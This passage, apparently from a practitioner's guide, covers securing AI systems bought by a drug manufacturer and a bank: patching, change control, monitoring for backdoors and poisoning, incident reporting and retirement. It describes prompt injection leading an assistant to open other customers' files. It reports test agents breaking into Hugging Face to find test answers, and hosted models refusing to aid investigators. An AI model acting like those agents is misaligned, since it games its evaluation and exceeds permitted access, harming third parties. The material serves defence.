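A patch can also help attackers, because they can compare the program before and after the patch to see where the flaw was. Google's researchers told Greig that attackers may be using AI to automate this comparison. A plant that takes three months to validate a patch could therefore be exposed for that long to a flaw that attackers know how to find.

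Medicines regulators ask for software updates to be both fast and controlled. The 2011 version of Annex 11 allows changes only "in a controlled manner" under a defined procedure. Under separate PIC/S guidance, quoted in *Change Control for Computerised Systems*, companies should apply security patches promptly while following change management principles. The conflict is sharper in the draft Annex 11 from PIC/S, which requires manufacturers to keep systems validated throughout their life but adds that they may have to install patches for critical flaws "immediately".

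The draft requires revalidation only after a significant change that could affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity, and many operating system patches will not have such an effect. If a manufacturer can't patch in time, the draft suggests isolating the system from networks and the internet. The bank's assistant can't run that way, but the vial line probably can for a few days if it stores its logs locally.

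Draft Annex 22 is stricter about the model. Under clause 10.1, the manufacturer must document any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, and evaluate whether the model needs retesting. The manufacturer must fully justify any decision not to retest. These requirements are reasonable even for a patch that seems unrelated to the model, since a new graphics driver can change the model's scores by rounding numbers differently.

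Some companies fail inspections because their procedures don't cover patches. *Change Control for Computerised Systems* describes a company whose procedure covered software updates but left out security patches, hardware faults and changes to user accounts. Companies also commonly fail to set a deadline for completing a change. *Section 15 Security*, a practitioner's commentary on the draft, raises the concern that many quality units are not ready for their new role in security, which would require them to judge the effect of patches they have never had to consider.

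Severity scores alone are a poor way to choose which patches come first. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends also considering whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether the company's own systems are exposed and how much harm an attack would do. If 40 patches a month apply to software on the inspection server and each takes four hours to assess fully, the work would take 160 hours, or about one employee's entire month. A quick check of exploitation and exposure might show that only two or three can't wait.

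### A procedure for an urgent patch

The manufacturer should approve the procedure before it needs it, so that staff only have to follow it and record the result. For the vial inspector it could work like this:

1. The supplier warns the manufacturer on the day it learns of the flaw. It names the affected component and states whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and whether the patch touches the model.
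2. Within four hours, the manufacturer's IT staff decide whether an attacker could reach the flaw on the inspection server. If so, they disconnect the server from the network until they have installed the patch.
3. IT staff check the patch's signature and install it on an identical spare computer, which then scores 10,000 stored images.
4. A program compares the scores with those from before the patch. No image may move from "reject" to "pass" or the reverse, and no score may move by more than 0.001.
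5. If the scores match, the quality manager on call approves the patch, and IT staff install it between batches.
6. Inspectors run a set of defective vials through the line before production restarts.
7. The quality unit completes the full assessment within five working days.

The stored images make this test quick. The line inspects 100,000 vials a day, so even at the line's normal pace the spare computer would need less than two and a half hours for 10,000 images. The test works because the model is static and deterministic, so every score should stay the same after a patch that doesn't affect the model. The manufacturer should keep these images separate from its acceptance test, so that repeated use doesn't spoil the acceptance test.

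Staff also need a way to undo the patch if it fails. NCSC New Zealand's *Minimum Cyber Security Standards*, which are for government bodies, include rollback procedures for this. But rolling back also restores the flaw, so the server has to stay off the network until a working patch arrives.

Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, as reproduced by cyberresilienceact.eu, software manufacturers must distribute security updates without delay and explain what users need to do. The Act also calls for automatic security updates where applicable. The vial manufacturer should turn automatic installation off, because an unannounced update would bypass its procedure, though the setting suits an office laptop. The EU technical standard in Springlex's *Article 10 Vulnerability and patch management* requires banks to check whether their technology suppliers report at least critical flaws in good time. The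 bank can test this by picking a recent flaw in the assistant's software and asking when the supplier learned of it and when it told the bank.

### Sorting the other changes

Most changes are less urgent, and how much testing they need depends on what they could affect. The notice periods below are reasonable starting points for the contract and do not come from a regulation.

| Change | Notice to the buyer | Retest before use | Who approves |
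|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patch | Same day | Stored images or a short set of messages; full assessment afterwards | Quality or security manager on call |
| New software library | 30 days | Stored images, speed and a scan for known flaws | System's owner and quality unit |
| Retraining | 60 days, with the list of changed labels | Full acceptance test for each kind of defect; new search for backdoors | Quality unit and an expert on the process |
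| New version of a hosted model | 30 days for the bank's own tests, after the supplier has finished | Full set of messages, prompt-injection tests and attempts to exceed permissions | Service's owner and head of security |
| Changed instructions to a language model | Five working days | Full set of messages and prompt-injection tests | Service's owner; head of security if files or tools are involved |

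Waiting briefly before installing a new release of a library can improve security. The corrupted release of LiteLLM in March 2026 was available for only 40 minutes, so a company that waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided it. Waiting makes sense only if the release doesn't fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

Retraining needs the most work, because any of the weights may change and earlier test results no longer apply. Changing even one sentence of the assistant's instructions can also affect every conversation. For example, if the supplier adds "do whatever you can to resolve a complaint", the assistant may begin promising refunds that the bank never authorised. The supplier should keep every version of the instructions, and the bank should see the exact wording of each change, because a summary such as "improved tone" would hide the problem.

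Some changes start with the buyer. Clause 10.1 of draft Annex 22 covers the physical objects that a model inspects, so a new type of glass vial requires an assessment even if nobody has touched the software. Bhandari's client found that its rating tool never gave one packaging site a "high". Pharmaceutical Online reports that the company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data wasn't used to train it.

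The draft Annex 11 requires periodic reviews to assess the combined effect of several changes, including changes in other systems. A new lamp, a new camera driver and a slightly higher reject score might each pass its own test but together let faint cracks through. The manufacturer should therefore repeat the full acceptance test periodically, perhaps once a year, even if no single change required it.

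### Changes agreed in advance

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. The supplier may then make the significant changes described in the plan, using the plan's methods, without submitting a new application for each one. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 edition.

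A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. In the 2024 edition, the FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes that the supplier can test. The protocol covers the new data, the retraining, the performance tests and how the update reaches users. If a modified model fails its acceptance criteria and the supplier can't resolve the failure, the supplier must record this and not release the change. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the 2025 edition also sets out when a change still needs a new submission.

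The FDA asks suppliers to compare each new model with both the original and the previous version. Comparing it with the original matters because small losses can accumulate. Suppose a supplier may release a retrained vial model if its defect detection rate is no more than one percentage point below the previous version's. After five retrainings, the rate could have fallen from 98% to 93% even though every version passed its test. Applying the same limit to a comparison with the original would block the second retrained model, whose rate would be 96%.

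Draft Annex 22 has no equivalent scheme, but the vial manufacturer and its supplier can write a similar plan for their own use. The plan could allow one retraining a year on images both firms have reviewed, keep the reject score unchanged, and require the new model to match the original on every kind of defect. The manufacturer would still assess each change as clause 10.1 requires, but it would already have agreed the tests and pass marks.

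Agreeing on changes in advance does create a security risk. People are less likely to question a change they expect from a plan, which helps an attacker who can get poisoned images into a planned retraining. The FDA recognises this risk, and its example questions for suppliers include how they will prevent someone from maliciously adding or deleting data and whether they have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. The plan for the vial model should cover both points and never allow a retraining to skip the review of changed labels.

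Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 (5.4%) had such a plan. In 74% of those plans, the supplier stated how it would notify users. Of these, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 30% included direct correspondence. A hospital could easily miss a revised instruction manual, so it should ask its supplier to send a direct message before every update to the scan reader. It should also ask whether it may refuse or postpone an update.

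### When the model belongs to a host

The bank faces a different problem, because the host can change or withdraw the language model without the bank's consent. Many hosts let customers request a model by a general name, which always points to the latest version, or by the name of a fixed version. The supplier should use the fixed version, so that the assistant doesn't change whenever the host releases a new one.

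Even when the supplier uses a fixed version of the model, the host might change the message filters, the hardware, or the software that runs the model without changing the version name. The supplier should ask which of these the name covers. The bank can look for changes the name doesn't cover by sending the assistant the same test messages every day.

These difficulties would make it hard to use a hosted language model for critical work in a drug plant, even if EMA decides to allow language models there. Clause 10.1 requires the manufacturer to assess a change before it happens, which it could do only if the host kept the old version running in the meantime. Clause 10.2 also requires the manufacturer to be able to detect unauthorised changes. To meet either requirement, it would need a fixed version and evidence of what the host is running.

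#### Planned retirement

Hosts retire old versions because running them costs money. When a host gives notice that it will retire a version, the supplier and the bank should agree on a date for each step. The supplier tests the assistant on the new version and adjusts the instructions, then the bank runs its own tests while customers keep using the old version. The draft Annex 11 is a useful guide because it calls for an agreement on how new versions are released and on the buyer's chance to test them first.

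If both versions are available for long enough, the supplier can move 5% of conversations to the new one and compare the two groups. The bank should choose simple enquiries for this trial. The tests should finish well before the old version's retirement date, because if the new version fails when the old one is about to be retired, the bank has to reduce what the assistant does or stop using it.

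#### Sudden withdrawal

A host can also lose the right to offer a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July. A contractual notice period would not have helped a bank that depended on one of them, because the host had no choice.

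Suppose the bank's assistant answers 3,000 messages a day and staff could take over 1,000 of them. After 19 days without the assistant, 38,000 messages would be waiting. The bank therefore needs a fallback, and different fallbacks survive different events:

| Fallback | When it helps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same maker | The maker loses only its newest models, as in June 2026 | Fails if the maker's whole service stops |
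| Another maker's model on another cloud | The first maker or its cloud stops | Needs its own instructions and tests |
| Open-weight model on the supplier's computers | Every outside host stops | Supplier has to run and protect it |
| Fixed menus and staff | No model is available | Slower; answers only common questions |

For most banks, the best backup is probably a model from another maker, with menus and staff to fall back on if that model also fails. The supplier has to test the backup model in advance and again whenever the assistant's instructions change, because a model last tested a year ago may no longer work with the assistant.

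If the fallback model follows hidden instructions more readily than the first model, an attacker could flood the first with requests until the assistant switches over. The bank should require the fallback to pass the same injection tests, or limit it to explaining fees. The limits in ordinary code must apply whichever model is running.

### What to watch and who can see it

The manufacturer knows its own line best, but the supplier can compare several plants that use the same model. If cracked vials begin to pass inspection at only one plant, someone may have tampered with the system there. If they begin to pass at every plant after an update, the update probably caused the problem.

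| Signal | Who sees it first | Who else needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected vials, sorted by defect | Manufacturer | Supplier, if the pattern changes |
| Similar faults at other plants | Supplier | Every manufacturer with that version |
| File or tool requests that ordinary code blocked | Bank's supplier | Bank's security team, the same day |
| Model version behind each answer | Bank's supplier | Bank |
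| Complaints and disputed payments | Bank | Supplier, without customers' names |
| Unusual numbers of queries | Host | Supplier, then bank |

The contract should name the people who receive these signals, since a warning sent to a general mailbox may go unread over a weekend. The supplier can tell one customer about a fault found at another without naming the other customer.

Clause 10.3 of draft Annex 22 requires the manufacturer to check the model's performance regularly, to detect changes in the system such as different lighting. Clause 10.4 requires the manufacturer to check whether the inputs are still of the kind the model was tested on, and to define measures of *drift*, a gradual change in those inputs. For the vial line, useful measures include the average brightness and sharpness of the images. For the assistant, the supplier could track the length, language and subject of the messages.

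Input measures will miss a careful evasion attack, because tiny pixel changes need not affect average brightness. Performance is also hard to measure on a live line, since nobody knows how many cracked vials the model has passed. Both buyers therefore need a *challenge set*, a collection of cases with known correct answers that they run through the live system at intervals.

Suppose the bank's set contains 200 messages and the assistant normally handles 190 of them correctly. That number would typically vary by about 3 from day to day (the standard deviation, √(200 × 0.95 × 0.05)), so an alarm set at 180 or fewer correct answers would rarely sound by chance. If the host substituted a model that got only 90% right, the alarm would have about an even chance of sounding on the first day and would probably sound within a few days. Forbidden actions need a separate rule. If the assistant tries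 to open another customer's file even once, the security team should investigate.

### Why the daily reject total is a poor alarm

The vial line rejects an average of 695 vials a day, but the total varies even when nothing is wrong. If defects and false rejections occur independently, the standard deviation is about the square root of the average, or 26. Factories often set alarm limits three standard deviations above and below the average, which here are 616 and 774. If the line were working normally, the daily total would fall outside these limits by chance only about once a year.

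An attack that makes the model pass all 20 cracked vials a day lowers the average by 19.6 rejects (98% of 20), to about 675, which is well within these limits. The chance that any one day's count falls below 616 is about 1%, so the manufacturer would wait about 90 days on average for an alarm. By then, about 1,800 cracked vials would have gone out.

Narrower limits don't solve the problem. With limits at two standard deviations, the alarm would sound by chance about every three weeks, and it would still have only about a 10% chance of catching the attack on a given day. Staff who investigate that many false alarms may stop taking the alarm seriously.

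Averaging over several days works better, because chance variation partly cancels out. The standard deviation of an average over *n* days is 26.4/√*n*. The fall of 19.6 rejects reaches three standard deviations when

3 × 26.4/√*n* = 19.6, which gives *n* ≈ 16.3.

The shift therefore takes about 17 days to reach the limit, and 340 cracked vials go out in that time. Even then, the alarm has only about a 50% chance of sounding, because the measured average could fall on either side of the limit. For a 90% chance, the manufacturer would have to average over about 34 days. A real line would probably do worse, because batches of glass differ and the daily total varies more than it would by chance alone.

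Sorting the rejected vials by defect reveals the attack much sooner. The rejects normally include about 20 cracked vials a day, and after the attack they include none. An inspector who looks through the day's 675 rejects would notice this on the first day. If sorting all of them every day is too much work, the manufacturer can run a challenge set instead.

#### Thirty cracked vials

Each day, inspectors run 30 cracked vials through the line. The approved model catches 98% of cracked vials, so it should normally miss at most one. The manufacturer could set the alarm to sound at four misses, which would happen by chance only about once a year. After the attack, the model accepts all 30 cracked vials, so the alarm sounds that day.

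The set would also expose a more cautious attack. If the altered model passes only half of the cracked vials, the daily average falls by about 10, and the shift takes about 66 days to reach the limit. But about 15 of the 30 challenge vials would pass, far more than the four needed for an alarm.

A challenge vial that passes could end up in a box for patients, so staff should run the set between batches, when the line holds no product, and count all 30 vials back afterwards. They should also vary the time and order. If the set always runs at 6 a.m., a hostile program could behave correctly for ten minutes each morning. Each vial needs an identifying number where the camera can't see it.

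Like the acceptance test, the set won't reveal a backdoor if none of its vials carry the trigger. The manufacturer can add vials with various marks, but it can't try every possible trigger.

Inspecting some of the passed vials by hand helps only a little. If 20 cracked vials a day carry the trigger, they are mixed in with about 99,300 passed vials. A random sample of 500 would include at least one on only about one day in ten. The electrical leak test, which examines every vial without using the camera, gives much better protection.

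### Telling drift from an attack

An attack and an innocent change can produce the same monitoring results. Rejects may fall because someone altered the model, because the plant switched to better glass or because a lamp is failing. The manufacturer can narrow down the cause by testing with both the challenge vials and the stored images, which go straight to the model without passing through the camera.

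| Stored images | Challenge vials | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores unchanged | Caught as usual | New glass or another change in production; a triggered backdoor is still possible |
| Scores unchanged | Many missed | Lamp, camera or reject gate; or someone altering the images on their way to the model |
| Scores changed | Many missed | Model, settings, software or hardware; tampering or an unapproved update |
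| Scores changed | Caught as usual | Small change in software or hardware, or an attack on defects that the challenge vials lack |

If the scores have changed, the hash check can show whether the files have also changed. If the hashes match, the cause may be a new driver or a change in the server's memory. Until the manufacturer knows the cause, it should treat the problem as a possible attack and follow the steps it has agreed for an alarm.

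The bank's case is harder because a language model's answers vary and the bank has no fixed scores to compare. If complaints about wrong fees double in a week, the host may have changed the model, someone may have planted a false price list, or the bank may have raised its fees and forgotten to update the approved document. The bank can distinguish these causes most quickly by checking the supplier's log of the documents and model version used for each answer.

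A slow attack is easy to mistake for drift. Suppose an altered model passes one more of each day's 20 cracked vials every week, until it passes all 20 after 20 weeks. If the manufacturer recalculates its limits every month from recent data, the limits will fall as the attack progresses. The manufacturer should base the limits on the acceptance results and change them only through change control, with a recorded reason.

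Retraining too quickly is a worse mistake. The FDA gives observed drift as an example of a possible trigger for retraining, which is sensible when the vials themselves have changed. But an attacker who can influence the images could cause the drift deliberately, prompting the supplier to train a new model on images the attacker has chosen. The two firms should find the cause before they retrain. If they can't, they should keep the approved model, inspect more vials by another method and leave the recent images out of the training data.

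## Handling an incident and retiring the system

When an alarm may mean an attack, the supplier and the regulated company must stop the harm without destroying evidence. They must also report the incident, sometimes within hours, and work out which past decisions it affected. When they retire the system, they must remove the data and access that an attacker could still use, while keeping the records that an inspector may want.

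### The order of the response

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to keep an incident response plan for their AI supply chain and to make sure that suppliers report incidents as soon as they discover them. A joint plan for the two examples could work like this:

1. Anyone who sees an agreed warning sign, such as four missed challenge vials or an attempt to open another customer's file, declares a suspected attack. They don't need a manager's permission.
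2. IT staff disconnect the inspection server from the network but leave it switched on, and copy its memory, weights, settings and logs. The bank asks its supplier and the host to save their own records.
3. The manufacturer stops the flow of vials. The bank limits the assistant to explaining fees, or turns it off.
4. The buyer switches to its fallback, after checking that the fallback doesn't share the suspect part.
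5. The buyer and supplier tell each other what they know, then notify regulators and, where necessary, customers.
6. They find the cause, using copies of the evidence.
7. They close the way in, rebuild the affected computers, replace passwords and keys, and restore a version from the register of approved models. The buyer tests it before use.
8. The buyer reviews the decisions the system made since the last proof that it worked.

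Copying the evidence and stopping the line should happen at the same time. The line inspects about 70 vials a minute, so an hour's delay would let through about one more cracked vial. The server can stay on while the line is stopped. Switching it off would erase any evidence of changes in its memory.

It is easy to forget to check the fallback, which can have the same fault as the system it replaces. An older vial model may have been trained on the same false labels, and a second language model that reads the same false price list will give the same wrong fee. The manufacturer should also keep an offline copy of the test images, because the comparison is useless if an attacker has altered them too.

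### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | Vial inspector | Bank assistant | How the firms can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in use | Manufacturer | Host | A restart clears memory; a reinstallation overwrites the files |
| Inputs | Manufacturer's stored images | Messages at the bank and supplier | Automatic deletion |
| Decisions and actions | Manufacturer's inspection log | Supplier's log of answers and file requests | An intruder edits the log |
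| Versions and settings | Manufacturer; supplier for release records | Supplier for instructions; host for the model | The host withdraws the old version |
| Training data and label changes | Supplier | Model's maker | Someone corrects the data before copying it |

If the contract doesn't cover evidence, each firm will handle it in its own way. An engineer at the vial supplier may try to help by reinstalling the model, which destroys the altered weights. The host may delete its logs after 30 days, so a bank that discovers an attack on day 35 will never learn which model version answered. The contract should require each firm to save its records within hours of a request, and should state how long the firm must keep them and who pays.

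The three firms also need to be able to match their records. Dubach recommends in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that events be recorded on one clock, and says that each party needs logs from which the others can reconstruct what happened. If the supplier's clock is seven minutes wrong and the assistant answers 3,000 messages a day, about 15 messages could match a single entry in the bank's log. The firms can avoid this problem by giving every message an identifying number that all three record.

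### Reporting deadlines

The bank has the shortest deadlines, which *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets for "major" incidents under DORA. Banks report under DORA instead of NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive. National laws implementing NIS2 cover many drug manufacturers, hospitals and technology firms. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to all these organizations when an incident involves personal data.

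| Rules | Who reports | When the clock starts | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Bank | Awareness of the incident; its classification as major | 4 hours after classification and normally no more than 24 hours after awareness; second report 72 hours after the first; final report one month after the latest update |
| NIS2 | Covered firms, mostly medium-sized or large | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report one month after the 72-hour report |
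| Cyber Resilience Act | Supplier, as manufacturer | Awareness of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or for a severe incident one month after the 72-hour report |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Supplier, as provider | Awareness of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
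| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Model's maker | Awareness of a serious incident | Without undue delay |
| GDPR | Firm that decides how the data is used, normally the buyer | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| EU device rules | Device maker | Awareness of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious harm to health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
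| US device rules | Device maker; hospital | Awareness of a reportable event | Maker: 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases. Hospital: 10 working days for a death or serious injury |
| EU medicines rules | Drug manufacturer | Discovery of a defect that may lead to a recall | Promptly, with no fixed number of hours |
| US medicines rules | Holder of the drug's approval | Receipt of information about certain defects | 3 working days |

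The AI Act will require a hospital or bank that uses a high-risk system to tell the provider immediately about a serious incident. This duty will probably have little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply, from December 2027. Under the GDPR, a supplier that handles personal data for a buyer must tell the buyer about a breach without undue delay.

#### Whether an attack on a model counts

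Under all these rules, the duty to report depends mainly on the effect of the incident, so poisoning or tampering does not automatically count.

Under DORA, an incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves malicious access that may lead to data losses or crosses at least two other thresholds, such as costs above €100,000. The rules don't mention prompt injection. If an injected instruction makes the assistant open another customer's file, the bank should treat that as malicious access, because the result is the same as if someone had opened it with a stolen password. A false price list that misleads 40 customers would probably not be a major incident.

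The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a flaw in a model's weights, but the supplier has to report one only if an attacker has exploited it. A supplier that discovers that an intruder has replaced the weights in its latest release probably has to report a severe incident, even if no customer has installed the release. The GDPR would not cover an attack on the vial model, because pictures of vials contain no personal data. If cracked vials may have reached patients, the manufacturer must report a quality defect under medicines rules, whatever the cause.

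A buyer that finds a backdoor during acceptance testing often doesn't have to report it. Under DORA, a bank can still voluntarily notify its regulator of a significant cyber threat, which is worth doing if other banks use the same model.

#### One incident at the bank

Suppose a customer hides an instruction in a letter. Because of an error in the supplier's latest update, the assistant opens another customer's file and reveals the details. The assistant supports a critical function, and the table is for a supplier covered by both NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act.

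| Time | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| Friday 11 December 2026, 16:00 | Bank discovers the disclosure and calls the supplier; its 24-hour DORA limit and 72-hour GDPR limit start |
| Friday, 16:30 | Supplier confirms the flaw; its own clocks start |
| Friday, 20:00 | Bank classifies the incident as major; the four-hour limit starts |
| Friday, 23:00 | Bank sends its first DORA report, an hour before the deadline |
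| Saturday, 16:30 | Supplier's 24-hour warnings due under NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act |
| Monday 14 December, 16:00 | Bank's GDPR notification due |
| Monday, 16:30 | Supplier's 72-hour reports due |
| Monday, 23:00 | Bank's second DORA report due |
| Thursday 17 December | Supplier releases a fix |
| Thursday 31 December | Supplier's final Cyber Resilience Act report due |
| Thursday 14 January 2027 | Final DORA and NIS2 reports due, if the firms sent their previous reports on 14 December |

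If a DORA reporting deadline falls on a weekend, some smaller financial firms can wait until noon on the next working day. Banks can't do this for their first two reports, so a bank whose supplier has no weekend contact would have to write them without the supplier's help. The first report needs only basic facts, such as when and how the bank discovered the incident. The second covers the attacker's techniques, where applicable. The final report must give the root cause, which the bank may be able to learn only from the supplier or host.

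If a supplier is slow to tell a bank about an incident, the bank's reporting period also starts later, because the bank can't report an incident it doesn't know about. This doesn't help the bank much, since the attack continues in the meantime and the bank's regulator may ask why the contract didn't require faster notice.

#### Proposed changes

The European Commission has proposed a single place to send incident reports under NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and some other laws, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*. The GDPR deadline would become 96 hours and apply only to high-risk breaches. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* points out that the plan does not yet cover AI incident reports, so a firm could still have to report one attack in two places.

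None of this is law yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 and still have to negotiate with Parliament. Until the law changes, firms should plan for the 72-hour deadline.

### Reviewing past decisions

Stopping an attack doesn't correct the decisions the system has already made. The manufacturer has to go back to the last proof that the vial model worked. If it watched only the average number of rejects, that proof could be 17 days old. A daily challenge set reduces the gap to one day:

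| | Average rejects only | Daily challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Days in question | 17 | 1 |
| Vials in question | 1,700,000 | 100,000 |
| Cracked vials passed | About 340 | About 20 |
| Time to re-inspect by hand, at 20,000 vials a day | 85 days | 5 days |

Stored images can make the work much faster. On another computer, the manufacturer uses a clean copy of the approved model to check the images of all the vials that passed. The approved model catches 98% of cracked vials, so it should flag about 333 of the 340. It should raise almost no false alarms, because the altered model classified all other vials as before and so had already rejected the good vials that the approved model would wrongly reject. The approved model would have missed the remaining seven or so cracked vials even without an attack.

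This works only if the manufacturer kept the images and can match each one to a vial. If it can match them only to a batch, it knows which batches contain cracked vials but still has to find those vials, preferably with an electrical leak test. The images must also be genuine. If the attacker replaced images on their way from the camera, the stored images may show good vials where the real vials were cracked.

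Some of the vials may have left the warehouse. Suppose the manufacturer holds each batch for 14 days while it tests for sterility. In the 17-day case, three days' production could already have shipped, or 300,000 vials, about 60 of them cracked. The manufacturer would have to discuss a recall with the regulator. In the one-day case, every vial would still be in the warehouse.

The cause can make the period longer. A backdoor from the training data calls into question every vial since that version of the model went into use, even if yesterday's hash matched. If that was 200 days ago, the manufacturer has 20 million vials to consider. It should therefore hold back the obvious batches at once and set the final period only when it knows the cause.

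The bank's review depends on the supplier's log. If someone planted a false price list five days ago, the assistant has answered about 15,000 messages since then, but the log may show that only 40 of those answers used the list. The bank can correct those 40 and repay any customers who lost money. Without a record of the documents behind each answer, the bank would have to read all 15,000.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

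In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of the model library Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and published its first account three days later.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and had checked that its published software was clean. It was still investigating whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords for programs, and to review recent account activity.

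According to a later report quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. Dubach adds that the agents gained write access to some of Hugging Face's source code, although the company found no unauthorised change that reached users. A customer needs to know about the access as well as the company's finding, because the access is a reason to check its own copies of the code.

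Hugging Face corrected details of its account several times. Dubach argues that dated corrections are a strength because they record what a company knew and when. A supplier should mark each statement to its customers as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected, so that it can warn them early without overstating what it knows.

OpenAI and Hugging Face were slow to connect their investigations. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July but did not realise until 20 July that both companies were investigating the same incident. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Firms that exchange lists of affected accounts on the first day should notice such a connection sooner.

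#### What users of its models had to check

A firm like the vial supplier, which adapts a public image model, needed to replace its tokens and find every model it had downloaded while the agents were inside, from 11 to 13 July. It then had to compare those files with earlier hashes or the maker's signature. If it stored its own models or images on the platform, it also had to check them for changes its staff hadn't made. The comparison would take minutes if the supplier had recorded the hash of its starting model in June, but if it had never recorded a hash, it would have to rely on Hugging Face's statement.

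The manufacturer needed only a short message from the supplier saying which public model the vial-inspection system was based on, when the supplier had downloaded it and whether the hash still matched. With an AI bill of materials, the manufacturer would have known to ask for this.

#### What bank commentators concluded

The incident did not directly affect the financial industry, but Crosman (2026), in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, saw it as a warning for banks that deploy AI agents. Other commentators focused on the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but they refused because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. BankingHub's *The new era of AI-driven cyber threats* considered the refusals a particularly serious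 problem for defenders.

PYMNTS's *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI’s Own Hack* concludes that banks need models they can inspect and run under their own control during an audit or an incident. It cites Capital One, which starts with open models and adapts them heavily but uses closed ones where it most needs capability.

The argument for open-weight models is stronger for investigations than for audits. Having the weights lets a bank rerun a decision and prevents a host from refusing or withdrawing the model, but it doesn't explain why the model made the decision. A bank can prepare for an investigation without replacing its customer assistant. Rob T. Lee of the security training organisation SANS advises keeping an open-weight model in reserve, on computers the company controls, and vetting it before an incident. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct events in about a day instead of the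 usual three or four. A small supplier probably can't run such a large model itself, but it can hire an investigation firm that does.

### Recovering from poisoning

If an intruder swapped the vial model's files after release, the manufacturer can remove the intruder and then restore the signed originals. Restoring an older version may not help after data poisoning, because that version may have been trained on the same poisoned data.

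Suppose the supplier released version 4.0 in March, 4.1 in June and 4.2 in September, and staff first notice missed cracks in October. The label log shows that the false labels date from April, so going back to 4.1 would only restore another poisoned version. Version 4.0 is the last clean one, but it may not recognise a type of glass that the plant introduced in July. The manufacturer would have to test 4.0 on current vials before using it, and the supplier would have to retrain the model if 4.0 failed.

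The supplier should also retrain the model if the poison was there from the start or if it can't establish when the poison was introduced. It must first remove the poisoned images and any labels that the poisoned model produced. It should then start from weights that predate the poison, because further training on clean data may leave a backdoor in place, as it did in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. The new model needs the full acceptance test, so the manufacturer should expect to rely on slower inspection methods for weeks.

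Developers would prefer to remove the effect of particular examples without retraining the whole model, which researchers call *machine unlearning*. One reliable method must be set up before training. The supplier divides its 50,000 images into ten parts, trains a small model on each, and decides on each vial by a vote of the ten models. If all 200 false labels are in one part, the supplier retrains only that part's model. If it assigned images to parts at random, however, the false labels would almost certainly be in all ten, and it would have to retrain all ten models. Grouping the images by source or date makes it more likely that poisoned examples from one account are in the same part. However, each model learns from fewer images, which may make the system less accurate.

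Some methods need less computing than retraining because they adjust the finished weights to weaken what the model learned from chosen examples. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tried several on image classifiers and language models and found that none removed the effects of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. These methods also all require the supplier to know which examples are poisoned. If a supplier offers to "unlearn" the false labels, the resulting model should have to pass the same tests as a retrained one. For a critical use, the manufacturer should insist on retraining.

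If the poisoning is in the weights of the bank's language model, the bank has to switch to another model. If it comes from a false document in the document store, the bank deletes it, and the supplier clears any saved answers or conversation summaries that repeat the false information. The bank and the supplier then ask the assistant the affected questions again.

### Retiring the system

A retired system can still be a security risk if its data, accounts or weights remain. Ncontracts' *July 2026 Vendor Management News* (2026) describes a breach at the software firm Klue that exposed customers' Salesforce data. The cause was a forgotten login from an old pilot project that was still active. Questionnaires and certificates often don't show whether a supplier closes such accounts.

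The two firms should start from their inventory of assets and assign each item to someone:

| Item | What happens to it | Evidence for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's data at the supplier | Supplier returns it in a usable format, then deletes its copies | List of what it deleted, where and when |
| Copies at sub-suppliers and in backups | Supplier has them deleted or gives the date they expire | Confirmation from each sub-supplier |
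| Models trained on the buyer's data | Supplier deletes them, or keeps them if the contract allows | List of versions and their training sets |
| Accounts, tokens and remote connections | Each firm closes those it controls | Failed login attempts with the old credentials |
| Weights on the buyer's computers | Buyer archives one copy and erases the rest | Record of the archive and the erased disks |

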